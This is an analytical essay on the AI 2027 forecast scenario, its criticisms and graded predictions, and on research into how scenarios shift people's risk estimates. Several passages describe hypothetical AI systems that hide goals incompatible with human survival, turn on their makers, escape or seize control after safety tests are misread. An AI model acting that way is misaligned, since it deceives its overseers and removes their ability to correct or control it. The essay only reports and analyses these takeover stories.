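They called the scenario their "best guess", described it as one of many possible futures, and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. These claims are compatible, but they leave it unclear how much of the detail was meant as prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had tried to choose the likeliest option for the big questions, such as whether AI systems would turn against their makers and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in details they knew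 were individually unlikely. In the story, the AI systems come to value power and other things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that only about a 10% or 20% chance, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is likely to be wrong.

### The most likely year and the median year

The date was similarly loose. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their median years, by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and his co-authors work, gives medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland at the time AI 2027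 was published.

The modal (most likely) year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the total probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. This person can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive later or not at all.

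Readers can tell little about how uncertain the authors were about the date from a title with one year in it and a single month-by-month storyline. Alexander's announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but several newspapers still reported that the authors had been confident about 2027. When the team published a new model at the end of 2025, some newspapers also compared the old modal year with the new median and so overstated how far the forecast had slipped. AI Futures Project complained about these errors but conceded that it had not displayed the old medians very prominently. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the top of the scenario which begins "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and explains that 2027 had been their modal year.

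Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. It moved to 2028 only two months before publication, when changing every date in the nearly finished story would have been a lot of work. One author has since argued that setting a scenario in the modal year is fine if that year isn't at the extreme end of the forecast and the writers are open about it. The team's other defence is that people who believe AGI may be close should say so loudly, so that everyone can see if they were wrong. Kokotajlo now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like", his third choice at the time, would have been a better title. That seems right, because the note on the website corrects the record only for people who visit it, and far more people have heard the title.

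### Three criticisms

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, argued that the scenario relied on vivid writing where it should have provided evidence. He described it as a thriller made to look like science, with interactive graphs and plenty of citations, and compared it to the Linda problem, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a more general one that includes it. He pointed out that the appendix on timelines showed only that AI systems might outperform the best human programmers by 2027, and only one of its three forecasts gave this at least a 50% chance. The scenario also requires those systems to develop drives of their own, turn on their makers and win, but it gives no probability for any of these steps.

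Marcus supplied some himself. He imagined eight independent steps with a 5% chance each, which he considered generous, and got 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that the chance of the race ending within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero". But the steps are unlikely to be independent, and if all eight always happened together, the answer would be 5%, more than a billion times higher. He also made up the 5% for the sake of argument. And he was calculating the chance of one exact story, in which tame human-like creatures end up sitting in offices admiring the AI's work, not the chance of an AI takeover in general.

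Marcus's complaint about the missing probabilities is stronger than his arithmetic. The authors reply that concrete predictions let people check later who was right, and one such check has gone against Marcus. He expected AI agents like the story's Agent-1 to remain buggy demonstrations for years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the coding agent Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

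The most technical criticism came from a computational physicist who examined the code of the model behind the dates. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had measured a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a person would need. Part of the model extrapolated that trend. In one version, AI systems start with tasks of 15 minutes, the length doubles after 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, so even infinitely many take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. In the model, AI systems can therefore complete infinitely long tasks in less than four years, whatever task length they start from. When someone changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for superhuman programmers,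 though its median moved to 2035.

The authors replied that such a curve needs to hold only for a limited period, and they still expected progress to speed up in roughly this way. But they dropped one of their arguments for it and admitted that a graph they had shared did not show a typical run of the model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, which the team later replaced. He had never relied on it completely. Its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for superhuman programmers, while his own was 2030. Kokotajlo had settled on the story's date of 2027 before the model was finished, using rougher reasoning. Errors in the model therefore do little to refute the story, but the model also supported it less than its graphs suggested.

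A third objection is that a writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave out delays. People planning a project make the same mistake, known as the planning fallacy, when they add up how long each stage should take and forget that some stage usually goes wrong. Suppose a story has twelve steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 10% chance of taking six. One month is the most likely duration for each step, so the story lasts a year and no single step looks rushed. But the average total is 21.6 months, and the chance of finishing within a year is 0.6¹², or about 0.2%.

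The team can answer that it chose 2027 first, based on Kokotajlo's overall view, and fitted the events to that year rather than adding up steps to reach it. That answers the objection to the date, but not to the month-to-month pace of events. If the objection is right, real events should lag behind the scenario, and so far they have.

### How the forecast has done

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the first nine months of the story with events. For each numerical prediction, they calculated how fast reality had moved as a percentage of the story's pace. They then grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories in several ways, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Their headline figure was roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this a worse measure,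 which gives more weight to categories with many predictions. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the headline figure to about 75%.

The average combines very different results. The story had AI systems scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the story. On METR's measure of task length, progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original model but only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph. The average therefore depends a good deal on choices the authors made while grading their own predictions. They published the full list of predictions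 and results, so anyone who would have chosen differently can recalculate it.

A pace of 75% means that AI progressed about a third faster in the story than in reality. An October 2026 review by the writer Benjamin Todd found that most forecasters had instead expected too little progress.

The record of forecasts for 2025 alone is more mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey of such forecasts and found that people had overshot, though not by enough to make forecasters as a whole change their minds much. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. So AI 2027 was somewhat too fast at a time when, if Todd is right, most forecasts were too slow. Expecting progress too soon is probably the less harmful error when preparing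 for AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates both later and earlier. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. In April both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, because AI systems had improved at programming faster than they expected. In a November podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 at slightly better than even. That milestone comes before AGI as the team defines it, so he is close to the dates in the story but hasn't quite returned to them.

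### Why a good start says little about the ending

AI 2027's race and slowdown endings share the same events until late 2027, so nothing that happens before then can show which ending is more likely. Even if the scenario had been right about everything in 2025 and 2026, that would have supported both endings equally.

Early accuracy might still raise the probability of a takeover compared with futures in which AI never becomes dangerous. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely those early events were if a takeover is coming than if it isn't. Someone might start with a 10% estimate of takeover risk, and think there was a 60% chance of seeing this much progress by now if the world is heading for a takeover and a 40% chance if it isn't. Seeing that progress should raise their estimate to about 14%. It doesn't rise further because plenty of people who expect no takeover also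 expected better coding agents and higher revenues.

The race ending depends on other claims: that automated research speeds itself up enormously, that the resulting systems have goals incompatible with human survival, that they hide those goals well enough, and that a handful of officials and executives make the wrong decision. Benchmark scores from 2025 are slight evidence about the first claim and almost none about the rest. The last is a prediction about politics, and Kokotajlo's 2021 post was less accurate about society than about technology. AI 2027 seems to have the same weakness. In its scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign of this by that summer.

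On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They agreed about the present more than Patel expected, but disagreed about what would follow. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that automated research would set off an explosive improvement in AI within three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They also disagreed about how well much more powerful systems would treat people, and whether it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo thought that humans would probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

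### From prediction to plan

In July 2026 the team published a scenario about such a slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors stress that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and claim only that it is plausible enough to aim for.

This changes which objections are fair. Showing that events are unlikely to unfold this way would weaken a forecast, but an unlikely plan can still be the best one available. The plan does have to be possible, and its steps have to lead to the result its authors claim. One of the first readers to comment objected that the scenario never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, which he thought politically tempting and perhaps unavoidable if superintelligence is as dangerous as the authors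 believe. Describing a single route to success also encourages the over-optimism that Kahneman and Tversky expected of planners.

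## Whether scenarios improve or distort risk estimates

Planners have long used scenarios to prepare for events they could not predict. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), the futurist Herman Kahn thought scenarios could provide "ersatz experience" of situations with no clear precedent, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. Readers of AI scenarios often use them instead to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

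### The case for and against

A scenario can show that something is possible. If someone thinks AI can't kill anyone because it has no body, a believable story in which an AI system pays people to do physical work for it is enough to refute that reason. Even Tversky and Kahneman, who distrusted scenarios as a way to estimate probabilities, accepted that they could show what is possible.

Writing a scenario also brings out assumptions that a general claim can leave unstated. Someone can say "AI will take over" without explaining why nobody switched the system off, but someone writing a month-by-month account has to explain it, and readers can then point to the month where they stop believing the account. Specific dates and quantities let people check the account later, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with AI 2027. A detailed scenario also puts some pressure on its critics to write down what they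 expect instead, which gives people a second account to compare with events.

The main argument against scenarios is that a story's coherence isn't evidence that its events are likely. A competent writer can make almost any sequence of events coherent, and can usually give the same events a different ending, as AI 2027 does. Suppose an engineer in a story ignores an alarm, which lets an AI system escape. A version in which she reads the log and the incident comes to nothing is just as coherent. Neither version contains any information about how often engineers ignore alarms.

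If Koehler was right that people neglect the alternatives while they suppose something is true, someone who spends an evening reading one scenario will also come away more confident in it, partly because they didn't consider any others.

### When a story should change an estimate

The probability of a catastrophe is the probability that it happens the way a scenario describes, plus the probability that it happens any other way. The scenario is usually a reason to change only the first probability.

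Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, entirely from people using AI to make weapons. She gives an AI system no chance of causing one on its own, because it has no body. She then reads the story about the system that pays people, thinks it over, and can't find anything to rule it out. If she now gives that route 2%, her total should rise to 7%. A second reader also starts at 5%, but 2 of his 5 percentage points already cover AI systems that act through paid helpers. He may find the story just as gripping, but he should stay at 5% unless it teaches him something new about one of the steps. Raising his estimate because the story felt convincing would count the same route twice.

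A scenario can also justify lowering an estimate. If a capable writer tries hard to connect the present to a catastrophe but still needs a step that makes no sense, that is some evidence that the route is difficult. A person's estimate before reading should equal the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who expects every scenario to make them more worried should therefore either be more worried already or distrust their reaction.

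### Experts who imagined many futures

For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and he reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. He also tested whether scenario exercises would improve forecasts by making the experts more open-minded.

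Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise about whether Canada would break up, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. When experts were asked simply whether it would happen, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. They then gave probabilities to more detailed futures, which combined election results, the referendum result, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. These added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. Presumably the foxes could see how each future might happen and gave some weight to all of them.

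People who run such exercises often finish by having everyone adjust their figures to add up to 100%, but this doesn't necessarily remove the distortion. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that a country breaks up. They then imagine four ways it could break up, at 10% each, and two ways it could hold together, at 40% each. The total is 120%, and scaling it back to 100% leaves a 33% chance of a break-up, because that outcome had more scenarios and each got a generous figure. Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. After adjusting their figures, they did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

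LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more for experts than for well-informed amateurs, and more when the scenario involved change than when things stayed the same. Extra detail moved the total probability assigned to the possible outcomes further from 100%. This is discouraging for AI forecasting, where specialists write detailed stories about drastic change. But LeCompte describes the evidence that the scenario exercises reduced accuracy as limited, and Tetlock's experts assigned probabilities to many branches, whereas most readers of an AI scenario see one story and no numbers. The exercises also helped experts remember their old forecasts more accurately when they went back over how things had looked in the past.

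### Training people to use scenarios

Scenarios did better in a later, larger experiment that also involved Tetlock. From 2011, the Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. In scenario training, people learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. In probability training, they learned to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

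The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. On the 85 questions that closed in the first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still.

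The benefit of scenario training was modest and inconsistent. In the middle two weeks of a question, people working alone averaged 0.40 with or without scenario training, compared with 0.36 with probability training (lower is better). In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams (0.24 against 0.22). Collins, in *Better forecasting*, puts the overall improvement at around 10% for both courses, but the project kept only probability training for its second year.

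Scenario training also included warnings against the errors Tetlock had found, such as predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. The experiment can't separate the effect of imagining futures from the effect of these warnings. It suggests that people can use scenarios without becoming worse forecasters, at least if they are also taught to avoid such errors. It is doubtful that this carries over to AI catastrophe. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so forecasters soon found out whether they were right, and they imagined their own futures instead of reading a story by someone defending a view.

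### What moves people's estimates of AI risk

The available studies of AI risk have mostly tested arguments rather than scenarios. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a poll of the American public that the group calls "small and scrappy". About 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read one short argument and estimated again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points after the real arguments.

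The poll also included a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates and third for how compelling people found it, and overall its results resembled those of the real arguments. One person rated a real argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Estimates also depended on the question's format, and started substantially lower when people chose from buttons showing ranges. An average change of 1.3 points is hard to interpret when the answers are this unstable.

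In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The early sample was small and separate from the 500 people in the main round, but its result fits the worry that people who hear only one side are responding partly to the absence of the other.

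A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event. The attendees' average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

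Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. One would expect this pattern if newcomers were learning of routes to catastrophe that experts had already included in their estimates, but also if newcomers were easier to persuade in general. Confidence rose along with the estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but Koehler's account of what happens when people suppose a hypothesis is true also predicts it.

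The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI is deadly may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. Neither the Harvard survey nor the AI Impacts poll varied the amount of detail in a story, so neither can show whether detail caused any of the change.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to testing a scenario. Field randomly gave AI experts one of four readings. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which he chose as a vivid scenario of the near future, and another was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".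 They became very slightly more concerned, but the readings had no statistically significant effect. One expert complained that their reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 of Field's 111 participants continued past the reading, which leaves about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups that small. The texts also differed in author, argument and subject, not just vividness, and the study measured agreement with statements rather than probability estimates.

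Stories can make a risk feel closer without making it seem more likely. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives with help from an AI system, in one experiment about cuts to science funding and in another about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with people who read an expert-written story, they felt the risk was closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, respectively. The effect on their policy views varied more, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. The experiments did not measure how probable people thought either event was. A reader shaken by an AI scenario could find that their risk estimate hasn't changed.

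No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either a detailed AI catastrophe scenario or a bare statement of the same outcome, and then compared their probability estimates. Such an experiment would need to test whether people think the detailed story is more likely than the bare outcome, as forecasters did in 1982 when asked about an invasion of Poland. It would also need to test whether reading the story changes their estimate of catastrophe by any route. Someone could commit the conjunction fallacy on the first question and still give a sensible answer to the second, which is the one that matters for decisions about AI.

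### The multiple-stage fallacy

Readers who know that detail makes a story less probable can overcorrect and underestimate the risk. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes how someone can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into many stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying the probabilities.

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

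Yudkowsky identified three errors that can produce such a result. The first is failing to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. Even people who know they should do this find it hard, because they have to imagine that Trump has already won four stages and that they were wrong about him. The second is treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. The third is being reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. If ten stages each have a 95% chance, given the ones before, the chain has about a 60% chance. Someone who cautiously says 80% for each will get about 11%.

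Marcus made the first error in his calculation for AI 2027, where he treated the story's steps as independent. *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that such arguments may be more persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made his probabilities conditional, that he knew of only one likely route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He also defended the method in general, saying it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. He added that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and that it works better than guessing the final figure. Two disputed examples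 are not enough to show that the method usually fails, and Kaufman was right to ask for more. But a business can measure how many customers pass each stage, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, describes how listing alternative routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%. Someone who finds 1% too extreme and gives each route 5% will get about 40%. Tetlock's experts inflated their totals similarly. Because people tend to give middling probabilities to each part of a question, splitting an outcome into required steps makes it look less likely, while splitting it into alternative routes makes it look more likely. A sceptic and a worried person can each choose the breakdown that supports their view without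 noticing.

### How to read a scenario

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for reading AI scenarios, but these results suggest a sensible order. A reader should first define the outcome, set a date, and write down how likely they think it is by then. Next they should list other ways it could happen, and ways it could be avoided, in comparable detail. The entries should not overlap, and their probabilities should add up to 100%. The reader should read the story only after finishing this list.

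For example, a reader who starts out estimating a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 might write down the figures in the first column below. They then read a story about an AI system that seizes control after its makers misread their safety tests, and learn that such tests are easier to misread than they had thought.

| What happens by 2050 | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system seizes control | 4% | 6% |
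| People use AI to kill on a huge scale | 3% | 3% |
| Humans gradually lose control | 2% | 2% |
| Some other AI catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| AI never becomes powerful enough | 20% | 20% |
| Safety methods work | 35% | 33% |
| Governments hold AI back in time | 15% | 15% |
| No catastrophe, for some other reason | 20% | 20% |

The risk estimate rises from 10% to 12%, so the combined probability of the other outcomes must fall by 2 points. Here the full reduction comes from "Safety methods work", because the new information bears on that outcome. A reader who wants to raise the risk estimate but can't say which other outcome has become less likely is probably responding to how exciting the story was, not to new information.

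The list can introduce errors. If the four kinds of catastrophe had added up to 25% when the reader's first estimate was 10%, either the first estimate left out some real routes or the list made each kind seem too likely. The reader has to work out which, since scaling all the probabilities down to total 100% would hide the problem. Anyone who splits a route into stages should also compare the product of the stages' probabilities with a direct estimate of the whole route, and look for the reason if the two differ widely.

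As a last check, the reader can try to write an equally believable ending in which the makers read their tests correctly. If they succeed and their estimate drops straight back to 10%, they were probably responding to the writing. If they still think the tests are easy to misread, the higher estimate should stand.
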